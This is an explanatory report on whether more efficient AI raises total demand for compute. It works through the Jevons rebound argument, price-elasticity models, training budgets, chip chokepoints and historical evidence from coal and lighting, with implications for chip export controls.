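# Does Cheaper AI Raise Total Demand for Compute? The Jevons Argument and Its Limits for Governance

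## What is the Jevons argument about AI and compute?

The Jevons argument holds that when artificial intelligence becomes more efficient, total demand for computation rises, because cheaper AI attracts so many new uses and makes so many larger projects worth attempting. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from an AI model with less computation, which would otherwise reduce the world's total need for computation and for the specialised chips that supply it. The reasoning comes from a Victorian book about coal. The argument matters to investors, who want to know whether chip makers will keep growing, and to governments that restrict the sale of advanced chips to influence who can build advanced AI. Those restrictions would lose much of their point if advanced AI stopped needing many chips.

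### Compute, and two ways of saving it

"Compute" is the computation used to train or run AI models. Engineers count it in single arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). During training, a model learns from data, and training a leading model takes many thousands of chips. Inference is any use of the finished model, such as answering a question or writing a program. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but users ask for a great many answers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) say that inference accounts for most AI compute, and cite an older estimate of 80 to 90 percent from the chip designer Nvidia. Companies that sell access to models measure this use in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a word fragment, and usually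 quote a price per million tokens.

AI can get cheaper because chips improve and deliver more operations per dollar, or because methods improve. A new model design or training technique can raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so that reaching the old level of performance takes fewer operations. Cheaper chips raise the number of operations performed even if spending stays the same, so a rise in total compute after a chip improvement is unsurprising. A better algorithm does not automatically raise that number. If it halves the operations a task needs and people keep doing the same tasks, compute falls by half.

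Training compute, at least, has not fallen. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, while the performance per dollar of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying far more chips. Algorithms also became more efficient over those years, so the record fits the Jevons argument, but it would fit equally well if developers had scaled up for other reasons while efficiency happened to improve.

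### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase total consumption. Many people in Britain feared that the country would run short of coal, and a common answer was that better engines and furnaces would stretch the supply. Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption. An industry's coal consumption, he pointed out, equals the number of works multiplied by the average consumption of each. If blast furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and demand for iron grows. In time, the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Where this did not happen within a single trade, Jevons expected growth in that trade to stimulate others that also burned coal.

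His main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early design wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high", as Jevons put it. In less than a century, the work that engines got from a bushel of coal rose ten- to fifteen-fold, and steam spread to mines, factories and town drains. Jevons also reported that Scottish ironmakers cut their coal use per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount while their total coal consumption rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew at least thirtyfold. This before-and-after comparison does not separate the growth caused by cheaper smelting from the growth that would have happened anyway. Jevons also excluded household fires, about a third of coal consumption, from his claim, and thought that coal saved there would mostly stay in the ground.

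Economists now treat this as a matter of degree. The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that is lost because greater efficiency leads to more use. If a driver who burns 1,000 litres of fuel a year buys a car that needs half as much per mile, the expected saving is 500 litres. If she then drives 20 percent further, she burns 600 litres and saves 400, so the rebound is 20 percent. If she drives more than twice as far, she burns more than she did at the start, and the rebound is above 100 percent. This report calls that a "Jevons effect" (energy economists also say "backfire"). Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* reports that most economists who study modern energy use find fairly small rebounds, so efficient cars and appliances save energy on balance. A minority reply that such studies miss effects that spread through the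 rest of the economy.

### The argument in four steps

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, brought the idea into the AI debate in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong models that it said it had built cheaply. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* spells out the translation: for coal read GPUs, and for turns of an engine's wheel read runs of an algorithm. The column adds that there is nothing truly paradoxical in this, only something counterintuitive, and that net use of the input "could plausibly go up or down". In the form that matters for policy, the argument has four steps:

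1. Greater algorithmic efficiency makes a given capability cheaper.
2. People and firms use more of the cheaper capability.
3. The extra use outweighs the saving on each task, so total compute rises.
4. Whoever controls the supply of advanced chips therefore keeps leverage over AI.

Each of these can fail separately. First, a saving in compute may not reach the buyer, because a developer that halves the operations behind each answer can leave its prices unchanged and keep the difference. Competition makes that harder. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes this year's plunge in token prices to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

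Lower prices may also do little to raise demand when people already have enough. In Planet Money's example, farmers became vastly more productive, but people did not eat vastly more, and agriculture's share of American workers fell from 40 percent around 1900 to under 2 percent. Something other than price may also limit use. If a lawyer has to check every contract that a model summarises, the lawyer's hours limit the number of contracts, however little the summaries cost. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's reasoning to the use of AI for evaluating work, says that rebound depends partly on such complementary costs and warns that the analogy "should not be converted into a law".

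The sharpest disagreement is over whether the extra use outweighs the saving. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) holds that demand from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is practically unbounded because more compute keeps improving the answers. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) finds it questionable at best that demand will grow as much as the technology companies need. The case for unbounded demand gives too little weight to users' limited budgets, since users may want better answers than they will pay for. Evidence from rented cloud computing, the most similar older market, is mixed. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites one study of Amazon's cloud in which a one-percent price cut raised use by 1.2 percent in 2013, and a more recent study of a different part of the market in which the increase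 was about 0.5 percent. Very roughly, an increase above one percent suggests a Jevons effect, and an increase below one percent suggests a net saving.

Growth in total compute does not establish that a government's leverage will last. A government could lose leverage even as total compute grew, if a rival learned to make its own chips or if the use that worried the government needed very few. It could also keep its leverage while total compute fell, provided that the most capable models still required thousands of chips. Jevons described a similar problem when he wrote that Britain could not keep its fuel-saving inventions to itself, since its commercial competitors could use them too. Algorithms spread in much the same way. This strengthens the argument for chip controls in one respect, because once everyone has the efficient method, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips. But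 it also weakens the argument, because people with few chips can now do more with them.

### What a chokepoint is

A chokepoint is a stage of the chip supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny others access. The clearest case is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the finest patterns, and according to MacroPolo each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit close to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts that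 the shortage will last through 2027.

Governments take an interest in compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone who obtains a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one person can use at a time. Sastry and colleagues list several consequences of this. Large AI installations are visible, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Owners can refuse to let others use their chips, and officials can count chips and measure what they do. There are also few suppliers to supervise.

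The control is still incomplete, and no single country holds it. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) find in *The Lithography Loophole* that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips on older lithography machines. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of those older machines too. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that his government opposed the bill's reach beyond American territory (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

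### Tokens, dollars, compute and electricity

The policy argument works only if compute rises, in particular compute on advanced chips. Outsiders can rarely see that quantity. Companies publish how many tokens they process and their revenue or spending, and energy agencies estimate electricity use. Writers on both sides then use whichever figure they have as if it measured compute.

In 2026, token use grew much faster than spending on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, its paid token use grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), because the average price of a token fell by 83 percent. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39 percent and spending hardly changed, so the article could be cited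 as evidence of either a boom or a plateau.

Spending is also an imprecise measure of compute, because a seller in a price war charges less for the same operations. Phillips reports that GPU rental prices rose this year while token prices plunged, so the cost of supplying AI and the price buyers pay for it moved in opposite directions. High rental prices suggest that chips are scarce, but they do not measure how many operations those chips performed.

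Electricity use grows more slowly than compute whenever hardware and buildings become more efficient. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) describes a case where the workload of data centres rose by 340 percent but their energy use rose by only 20 to 70 percent. Energy per unit of work must have fallen by between 60 and 75 percent. A modest rise in electricity use can therefore accompany a much larger rise in computing.

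Tokens and compute are the easiest pair to confuse, since every token takes some compute to produce. But a large model performs many more operations per token than a small one, and its tokens usually cost more for that reason. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites a survey of businesses in which open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, account for 19 percent of the tokens and 4 percent of the spending. The number of tokens per answer also varies. On a standard set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used about ten times as many tokens at its maximum effort setting as at its low one.

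The numbers can diverge widely. In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses a large model to read its claims letters, then switches to a newer, much smaller model that does the job equally well. Because reading is now so cheap, the insurer also has the new model read its old correspondence.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 times as many |
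| Operations per token | 1 trillion | 20 billion | one-fiftieth |
| Total operations per day | 100 quintillion | 20 quintillion | one-fifth |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $0.50 | one-twentieth |
| Daily bill | $1,000 | $500 | one-half |

The insurer's compute has fallen by 80 percent even though it uses ten times as many tokens, so a chart of its token count alone would wrongly suggest a Jevons effect. If both models run on the same kind of chip, its electricity use has fallen by about as much. The smaller model would produce a Jevons effect only if the insurer used more than fifty times as many tokens as before, because only then would its compute exceed the old level.

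## Under what conditions does efficiency raise total compute use?

If the price of compute stays constant, better algorithms raise total compute use only when the price elasticity of demand for AI services is above one. This elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. The insurer in the example above had an elasticity of about 0.8. It bought ten times as many tokens after a twentyfold price cut, and its compute use fell.

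### The threshold at one

Suppose people buy AI services in some standard unit, such as a summary of fixed length and quality. Let e be the number of summaries that one unit of compute yields, and c the price of a unit of compute. Each summary then takes 1/e units of compute and costs c/e to produce. If competition pushes the price down to cost, buyers pay c/e as well. Suppose also that the elasticity is the same at every price, and call it ε. The number of summaries that buyers want is

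S = A · (c/e)^(−ε)

where A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of users, their incomes and the quality of the model. Total compute is the number of summaries multiplied by the compute behind each one, S/e, which gives

C = A · c^(−ε) · e^(ε−1)

Efficiency affects this total in two ways. It makes summaries cheaper, which multiplies demand by e^ε, and it reduces the compute behind each summary, which divides the total by e. When ε is above one the growth in demand wins, and when ε is below one the saving wins. A tenfold gain in efficiency has these effects:

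| Elasticity | AI services bought | Compute used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times the old level | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.11 | 12.9 times as many | 1.29 times the old level | 132% |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 10 times the old level | 1,100% |

AI use grows in every row, even where compute falls. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the elasticity of 1.11 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* from how token use at one host of a model responds to that host's price. Some of that response is customers switching between hosts, which adds nothing to total use, so they expect the elasticity of the whole market to be smaller. When elasticity is close to 1, a small difference in its value can determine whether compute rises or falls, but the change in compute is modest. At an elasticity of 0.9, the same tenfold efficiency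 gain would cut compute by about a fifth.

Assuming a constant elasticity keeps the algebra simple, but the elasticity of real demand can change as the price falls. For example, buyers might want 10 summaries a day at $9 each, 50 at $5 and 90 at $1. If the price of compute stays constant, daily spending is proportional to the compute used, and it rises from $90 to $250 before falling back to $90. Efficiency therefore raises compute use while the service is expensive and reduces it once most people have what they want. Someone who had seen only the fall from $9 to $5 would have measured a strong Jevons effect and forecast that compute use would keep rising.

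How long buyers have to react also matters. Demirer and colleagues point out that firms need time to decide whether and how much to use language models, so a price change may have little effect on demand within days but a large effect over several years. An elasticity below one in daily data therefore does not rule out a Jevons effect over a decade, though it is not evidence for one.

### When the buyer's cost falls by less

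The condition becomes harder to meet if sellers keep part of the saving. A constant percentage markup makes no difference, because the price still falls tenfold when the cost does. But if a tenfold efficiency gain lowers the price only 3.2-fold, demand still has to grow tenfold to keep compute use level, which takes an elasticity of two. If sellers don't lower the price at all, demand stays the same and compute use falls by 90 percent, however sensitive buyers are to price.

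Costs that AI does not reduce have a similar effect. If a task needs $1 of AI and $9 of a person's time to check the result, a tenfold gain in AI efficiency lowers the full cost from $10 to $9.10. Even if demand for the task has an elasticity of two, people buy only 21 percent more of it, and compute use falls to 12 percent of its old level. For small changes, the elasticity of demand for compute is the elasticity of demand for the task multiplied by AI's share of the cost. If that share is one tenth, compute use rises only if the elasticity of demand for the task is above ten.

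This makes checking an important case, since AI can also do some of it. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* proposes, as a hypothesis for research, that organisations will buy more machine evaluation in total if its cost and delay fall far enough, if they have a large unmet need for evaluation, and if complementary costs do not dominate. If the hypothesis is right, cheaper AI would also lower the cost of the checking that limits other uses, and AI's share of a task's cost could rise from one tenth to nearly all. The effect would be smaller if people still had to check the AI's evaluations.

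### Cheaper chips and scarce chips

When chips get cheaper, each summary still takes the same number of operations, so total compute use rises at any positive elasticity of demand. If the price of compute falls tenfold, buyers use 3.2 times as much at an elasticity of 0.5 and 100 times as much at an elasticity of 2.

Spending is another matter. It equals c multiplied by C, or

Spending = A · (c/e)^(1−ε)

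Spending depends only on the ratio c/e, so a better algorithm and a cheaper chip affect it in the same way, and either one raises it only if the elasticity is above one. At an elasticity of 0.5, making compute ten times cheaper more than triples the number of operations but cuts total spending by two thirds. This matters for anyone who counts chips, because if a new chip does ten times the work at the old price per chip, the number of chips sold changes in proportion to spending and can fall while the number of operations rises sharply.

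So far the supply of compute has been unlimited at the going price. In the short run it is closer to fixed, because new factories and data centres take years to build. Total compute then cannot rise, whatever the elasticity, and stronger demand shows up in the rent that chip owners charge. Setting C to a constant in the formula gives

c = constant · e^((ε−1)/ε)

If the supply of compute is fixed and demand has an elasticity of two, a tenfold efficiency gain raises rents to about 3.2 times their old level. The price of a summary still falls to about a third of what it was, and the same chips produce ten times as many summaries. With an elasticity of 0.5, rents fall to a tenth, because the chips can now produce more than people want at anything near the old price. When supply is neither fixed nor unlimited, demand affects both the amount of compute and its rent. If each one-percent rise in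 rents brings one percent more compute to market, a tenfold gain at an elasticity of two raises both to about 2.2 times their old levels. The threshold is an elasticity of one however supply responds.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes a shortage of this kind in a model of AI pricing. The price of a token in the model is the sum of a basic operating cost, a markup that grows with the seller's market share, and a congestion premium. The premium is five times as high at 90 percent of capacity as at 50 percent, and fifty times as high at 99 percent as at 50 percent. A developer with nearly full data centres has little reason to pass on an efficiency gain until it has room for the customers a lower price would bring.

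The memory shortage and this year's rise in GPU rents suggest a market near the fixed-supply case. An elasticity above one would cause rents to rise as algorithms improve, but so would any other surge in demand.

### Choosing a training budget

Training needs separate treatment because a developer decides how large a run to pay for, rather than buying runs in large numbers. A run's effective compute is efficiency times the compute used (e · C), so doubling either has the same effect on the finished model. The developer adds compute until the last unit brings in just what it costs, so the effect of efficiency on compute use depends on how the model's value grows with effective compute.

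If value grows as a power of effective compute, with an exponent α between zero and one, the best budget is proportional to e^(α/(1−α)), where e is efficiency. When α is one half, quadrupling effective compute doubles the model's value, and a tenfold efficiency gain makes it worthwhile to use ten times as much compute. When α is only 0.2, the same gain still raises the best budget by a factor of 1.8. The budget rises because each dollar buys more improvement, and further improvement remains valuable enough to justify the extra spending.

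If value grows with the logarithm of effective compute, every tenfold increase is worth the same amount, say $1 billion. The best compute budget is then $434 million, whatever the efficiency. A better algorithm adds the same value at any budget, so it doesn't change the gain from the next dollar of compute.

If value saturates, the compute budget falls as efficiency improves. A developer that needs only a fixed level of performance can cut its compute to a tenth after a tenfold efficiency gain. If value approaches its ceiling more gradually, with the remaining shortfall halving each time effective compute doubles, the same gain reduces the budget to 0.32 times its old level. These cases match the elasticities in the table, since effective compute costs c/e per unit and an exponent of α gives an elasticity of 1/(1−α). Logarithmic value gives an elasticity of one, the borderline case in which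 the budget stays the same.

In early 2025, during the debate over DeepSeek's cheaply trained models, the research group Epoch AI used the term "performance effect" for the incentive to build bigger models after an efficiency gain. It contrasted this with an "access effect", in which more developers can reach a level of performance that others already have. Some improvements mainly produce the access effect, such as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. But Epoch AI expected several of DeepSeek's changes to model design to keep helping at larger scales than anyone had tried, and so expected leading developers to want bigger training runs than they had planned.

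Epoch AI supports this with scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as developers increase its training compute. This support is weaker than it looks, because performance improves with compute in all the cases above, including the saturating one, and the budget depends on how fast the *value* of the improvement tails off. As Zhang and Zhang describe the laws, a model's prediction error falls towards a floor, and the floor is higher if data stays fixed while compute grows. Taken alone, this is the saturating shape. But they assume that economic value grows much faster than the error shrinks, because a slightly better model may become able to write working programs. They therefore set returns to scale at 1.3, so that increasing compute and data together by one percent raises capability by 1.3 percent. The assumption is plausible for some tasks, but much of the argument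 depends on it.

Limited data is the other obstacle to rising compute use. In Zhang and Zhang's formula, compute and data are complements, so adding compute without adding data helps only up to a limit. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that reasoning models escape this limit because they can generate and evaluate their own training material through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The paper predicts that developers will reinvest even a tenfold hardware gain and a thousandfold software gain in deeper reasoning and larger deployments. But full reinvestment doesn't necessarily raise total compute use. In the logarithmic case, the developer puts the whole software gain into a better model and uses exactly as much compute as before. For total compute to rise, developers also have to spend more.

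### Substitution for other goods and for labour

Epoch AI also concluded that cheaper AI raises total demand for compute, but it did not rely on Jevons. It found the comparison with energy misleading, partly because rebounds differ so much between markets. More efficient use of water, unlike better fuel economy in cars, has often increased total consumption. Epoch AI proposed using the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods instead, which measures how readily buyers replace one with the other when their relative price changes.

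If this elasticity of substitution is above one, AI is a gross substitute, and its share of total spending rises as it gets cheaper. If it is below one, AI is a gross complement, something people use alongside other things in fairly steady proportions, and its share falls as it gets cheaper. Suppose an economy spends $1 of every $100 on AI, and AI becomes ten times cheaper. With an elasticity of two, AI's share rises to about $9 of every $100. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to about 30 cents.

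This is nearly the same test as before. While AI is a small part of the economy, its price elasticity of demand roughly equals its elasticity of substitution, and both have their threshold at one. The reformulation also helps explain where the extra demand would come from. It implies that the effect weakens as AI's share of spending grows, because less other spending remains to capture and the price elasticity moves towards one. If the elasticity of substitution were two and AI already accounted for 60 percent of spending, the price elasticity would be 1.4.

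Epoch AI took seriously the possibility that AI would follow ordinary computing, whose share of the American economy rose for decades and then declined. Most people have little use for a second mobile phone. Similarly, once nearly everyone has a good language model for routine tasks, halving the compute per answer would roughly halve the total compute used for those tasks. Epoch AI thought AI could avoid this pattern because it may substitute for workers. Wages and other compensation make up about 60 percent of American GDP, while all computing hardware accounted for about 0.6 percent when Epoch AI wrote. If AI could do everything that workers do, businesses would have reason to spend on compute what they now pay workers, and compute spending could rise a hundredfold even without economic growth.

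The hundredfold figure assumes more than perfect substitution. Perfect substitution explains why a firm would switch to AI, but we can infer little from it about how much AI work the firm will then buy. A firm that pays a clerk $50,000 a year will switch if an AI can do the same work for $500. If it needs no more clerical work than before, its spending on that work falls by 99 percent. It would have to buy a hundred times as much to keep its spending the same.

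Spending on compute would approach the old wage bill if chips were too scarce to replace all the clerks at once. Firms would bid up chip rents until the AI cost nearly as much as a clerk, and much of the money now paid to workers would go to chip owners. This is the fixed-supply case again, in which spending can rise hugely while physical compute rises only modestly. Epoch AI's conclusion is about spending, so it does not carry over directly to the number of operations or chips.

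Epoch AI acknowledged that the dispute depends on whether AI will keep opening new uses, and said the most likely next one was agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The prediction about agents has held up. In a later version of their paper, Zhang and Zhang report that coding agents dominate recent traffic on OpenRouter. One large new use is some evidence that demand won't saturate early, though programming is a small part of paid work.

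### Redesigning systems around cheap calls

In Zhang and Zhang's model, elastic demand comes from the firms that build products on top of AI models. Each firm chooses how complex to make its system, meaning how many reasoning steps it runs, how many outside tools it calls and how much context it keeps in memory. Greater complexity makes the model more productive, with diminishing returns, while the number of tokens per unit of output rises linearly. A firm that sends the model one short prompt when tokens are expensive can afford to have it plan, search, check and try again when they become cheap. One question from a user may then set off hundreds of internal steps.

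The elasticity of demand for tokens then has two parts. Cheaper tokens let firms sell more output, which Zhang and Zhang call the scale effect, and lead them to use more tokens per unit of output. Suppose output rises by 0.6 percent for each one-percent fall in the token price, and tokens per unit of output rise by 0.8 percent for each one-percent increase in complexity. The elasticity exceeds one only if complexity rises by more than 0.5 percent for each one-percent price cut.

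The mechanism is convincing as a description of what developers do, but the paper's claim to prove a Jevons effect "under general conditions" goes too far. Its central proposition is that spending on tokens rises when the price falls *if* complexity responds strongly enough to price. This is the condition that the price elasticity of demand exceeds one, split into its parts, and whether the response is strong enough remains an open question.

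Zhang and Zhang simulate four model developers and fifty firms that build on their models. When the token price is halved, the firms deepen their reasoning by 45 percent, expand memory by 38 percent and use 25 percent more tools, and the estimated elasticity is 1.42. On a demand curve with that constant elasticity, halving the price would multiply token use by 2.7 and raise revenue by about a third. The formula printed in the paper, which divides the percentage change in quantity by the percentage change in price, is too imprecise for a price change this large. It would imply 71 percent more tokens and lower revenue, although the paper reports that revenue rose.

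The bigger problem is that the 1.42 depends on choices Zhang and Zhang made. They chose the equations and many of the parameters, including one that makes an advanced system use ten times as many tokens as a simple prompt. They also impose the lower price from outside the model, so the congestion premium in their pricing formula cannot push it back up. The ten firms whose choices they plot share the same production function, so it is unsurprising that all ten redesign their systems at the same moment, though Zhang and Zhang take this as a sign of robustness.

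The later version of the paper, retitled *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tests the mechanism against OpenRouter data. Zhang and Zhang measure how tokens per request, their stand-in for complexity, vary with price. They estimate with one method that a one-percent price cut raises tokens per request by 0.12 percent. Another method, which failed a statistical test of its assumptions, gives a decrease of 0.19 percent. They conclude that they cannot establish even the direction of the effect, and set it to zero for the rest of the analysis. The effect is hard to isolate partly because people give their most complicated work to the most capable models, which tend to be expensive. The data therefore do not refute the mechanism, but they do not support the simulated 1.42 either.

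The other half of the model covers rivalry between developers. Customers compare models, so a new release by one company reduces the value of its rivals' existing models, even though those models work as well as before. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. In the simulation, a leading developer that stops investing loses about 23 percent of its position a year. They present this as a precise match with theory, but the match depends on using a coefficient of 1.5. With four developers, their formula gives a coefficient of about 2.9 and a loss of about 37 percent.

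Real data from OpenRouter support the claim that AI models lose their value quickly, mainly through competition. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue in 10 to 14 weeks, and newer models from rival companies accounted for about four fifths of the decline in usage share over the first year.

It is less clear that rivalry between developers produces a Jevons effect. Suppose a new training method doubles what every developer gets from its compute. In Zhang and Zhang's formula for market shares, the gain multiplies each company's capability by the same factor and cancels out, so developers competing for a fixed amount of revenue would spend the same as before. Rivalry does discourage them from cutting their budgets once their models are good enough, because customers would leave for something better. But budgets would rise only if the new method enlarged the market, or reached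 some developers before others and set off a race to catch up. Zhang and Zhang also give a minimum share of revenue that a developer must invest to hold its position. Better algorithms raise that minimum by making the frontier move faster, but also lower it by making research spending more productive.

### Movement along a demand curve and shifts of the curve

In the formula for total compute, A covers everything that affects demand except price. If A stays the same and people buy more because the price fell, that is a movement along the demand curve. If A rises, people want more at every price, which shifts the curve. A Jevons effect, as the formula defines it, is a movement along the curve, but growth in compute use over time combines both.

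Suppose compute use grows fivefold while algorithms become ten times as efficient and the price of compute stays the same. If A stayed constant, the elasticity was about 1.7. But the same growth is consistent with an elasticity of 2 if A fell by half, or 0.5 if A rose about sixteenfold. In the last case, efficiency cut compute use by about two thirds relative to what it would otherwise have been, but the rise in A more than offset the reduction.

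Spending on compute rose by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms improved. Efficiency gains therefore did not reduce spending by more than other factors raised it, but spending might have risen further without them. Epoch AI overlooked that possibility when it wrote that the record "directly contradict[s]" the idea that better algorithms reduce spending on compute. Similarly, paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold while the average price fell 83 percent, which would imply an elasticity of about 2.1 if both changes reflected movement along a single demand curve. But the models also improved over those months, new products reached the market, and some customers may have moved existing work to OpenRouter from elsewhere.

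Better models are probably the most important of these shifts. Zhang and Zhang report that coding agents used about 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the price of a given quality of model fell. Some of the increase may be a response to price, but some must also reflect agents' improved ability to stay on track during longer tasks, which people would have paid for in March if it had been available.

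The distinction is less clear when efficiency itself causes the shift. A developer that spends an efficiency gain on a more capable model raises A, because the model attracts uses that its predecessor would not have attracted at any price. Suppose each one-percent gain in efficiency increases demand by γ percent in this way, at an unchanged price. Total compute is then proportional to e^(γ+ε−1), so it rises with efficiency when γ + ε exceeds one. With an elasticity ε of only 0.5 and a γ of 0.7, a tenfold efficiency gain would increase compute by about 60 percent.

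This is the best version of Epoch AI's case, since it allows efficiency to raise total compute even where buyers respond weakly to price. It is also the hardest to test. Demirer and colleagues compare hosts that sell the same model on the same day, which keeps quality constant and gives a cleaner estimate of ε but leaves out γ. A study that followed the market across generations of models would capture both, but it would have to separate the improvements that came from better algorithms from those that came from spending more on chips.

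## What happened to total use in coal, lighting and earlier computing?

Greater efficiency probably increased coal use in Victorian industry and fuel use for lighting before about 1900. In rich countries today, greater efficiency usually saves energy, though less than engineers expect. Computing and optical fibre are mixed cases, because people kept using more of both but their spending did not grow as fast as their use.

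### Energy in rich countries today

For a small efficiency gain, the direct rebound (extra use of the service that became cheaper) equals the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.25, extra use cancels 25 percent of the energy saving. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) selected the most reliable estimates for driving and household electricity in developed countries, which imply direct rebounds of 5 to 40 percent, mostly below 25. American drivers also became less responsive to gasoline prices. A one-percent fall in price raised purchases by 0.2 to 0.3 percent in the late 1970s, but by less than 0.1 percent in the early 2000s.

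Rebounds can be larger when new equipment is better as well as more efficient. When a Mexican programme helped households replace old appliances, new refrigerators cut electricity use by only 7 percent and new air conditioners increased it. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that the new refrigerators were bigger and the air conditioners quieter, which would make part of the extra use a response to quality.

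Direct rebound leaves out effects on the rest of the economy. Drivers of more efficient cars spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make, and their lower demand for oil reduces its world price, so other buyers burn more. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that this price effect offsets 20 to 30 percent of the oil saving. It cannot offset all of it, because the price stays down only while total demand is lower than before. For efficiency to raise total energy use, it would have to make the economy grow, or shift towards energy-intensive activities, enough to outweigh the remaining saving. Gillingham and colleagues doubt this happens, because energy is mostly a complement to other inputs. A factory with better motors, for example, still needs workers and materials for every unit it makes. Their guess, which they call subjective, is that total rebound rarely exceeds 60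 percent.

Studies of whole economies tend to find larger rebounds. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 of them in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*. The average rebound was 58 percent in the 21 studies that simulate all of an economy's markets together, and 71 percent in the 12 that used other methods. These averages are only a rough guide, because individual results vary enormously. One simulation gives about 30 percent for the United Kingdom and another about 130 percent for Scotland, largely because Scotland can sell cheaper electricity to the rest of Britain, while the UK as a whole exports little electricity. One of the other 12 studies has country estimates from minus 2,716 percent for Brazil to 636 percent for Indonesia, which Brockway and colleagues find implausible.

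*Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?* (Berner, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the higher recent estimates for rich countries, with rebounds of 78 to 101 percent after two years in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the United States. Its method attributes to efficiency any drop in energy use that output, energy prices and dozens of other economic series do not explain. If some of those drops were temporary and had another cause, the recovery afterwards would look like a rebound. Even if the estimates are accurate, they mean that efficiency saves little or no energy, which is well short of the tenfold growth in coal use that Jevons described among Scottish ironmakers.

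### Why coal may have been different

Fuel made up so much of the cost of early steam power that saving coal made the power much cheaper. Most of the mines, mills and drainage works that could use an engine did not yet have one. More efficient engines therefore brought in customers who had not burned coal for power before, whereas most buyers of more efficient cars already drive.

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, cite a proposal that radical inventions such as the steam engine produce large rebounds, while refinements of existing technology produce small ones. The proposal is plausible but of little use for prediction if we can recognise a radical invention only by the growth that followed it. Jevons's argument requires a rebound above 100 percent, and even the industrial era does not clearly show one for a whole economy. Brockway and colleagues report a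 model of Sweden from 1850 to 2000, a period that includes its industrialisation, with a rebound of 50 to 60 percent. That result depends heavily on how easily the model lets producers substitute energy for other inputs.

### Artificial light before and after 1900

Lighting has the best long record. Fouquet and Pearson reconstructed the price and consumption of light in Britain over three centuries, in lumen-hours. A million lumen-hours is roughly the light of an old 60-watt bulb burning for 1,400 hours. Multiplying price by consumption gives total spending, here in pounds of the year 2000:

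| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Light used (billion lumen-hours) | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 18 | £0.14 billion |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 355 | £0.9 billion |
| 1900 | £250 | 10,500 | £2.6 billion |
| 1950 | £18 | 155,000 | £2.8 billion |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 775,000 | £1.9 billion |

In the nineteenth century, the price of light fell 32-fold and spending on it rose 18-fold. In the twentieth, the price fell 100-fold and spending fell by about a quarter, even though the population grew and average income rose fivefold. Spending on light was about 2 percent of average income in 1900 and 0.2 percent in 2000.

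Rising incomes account for much of the Victorian growth in lighting use, so Fouquet and Pearson estimated the effect of price separately. They put the price elasticity at about 1.2 until the 1840s, 1.7 in the 1860s, and below 1 from about 1900. If they are right, better lamps increased energy use for lighting until about 1900 and have reduced it since, compared with what people would otherwise have used.

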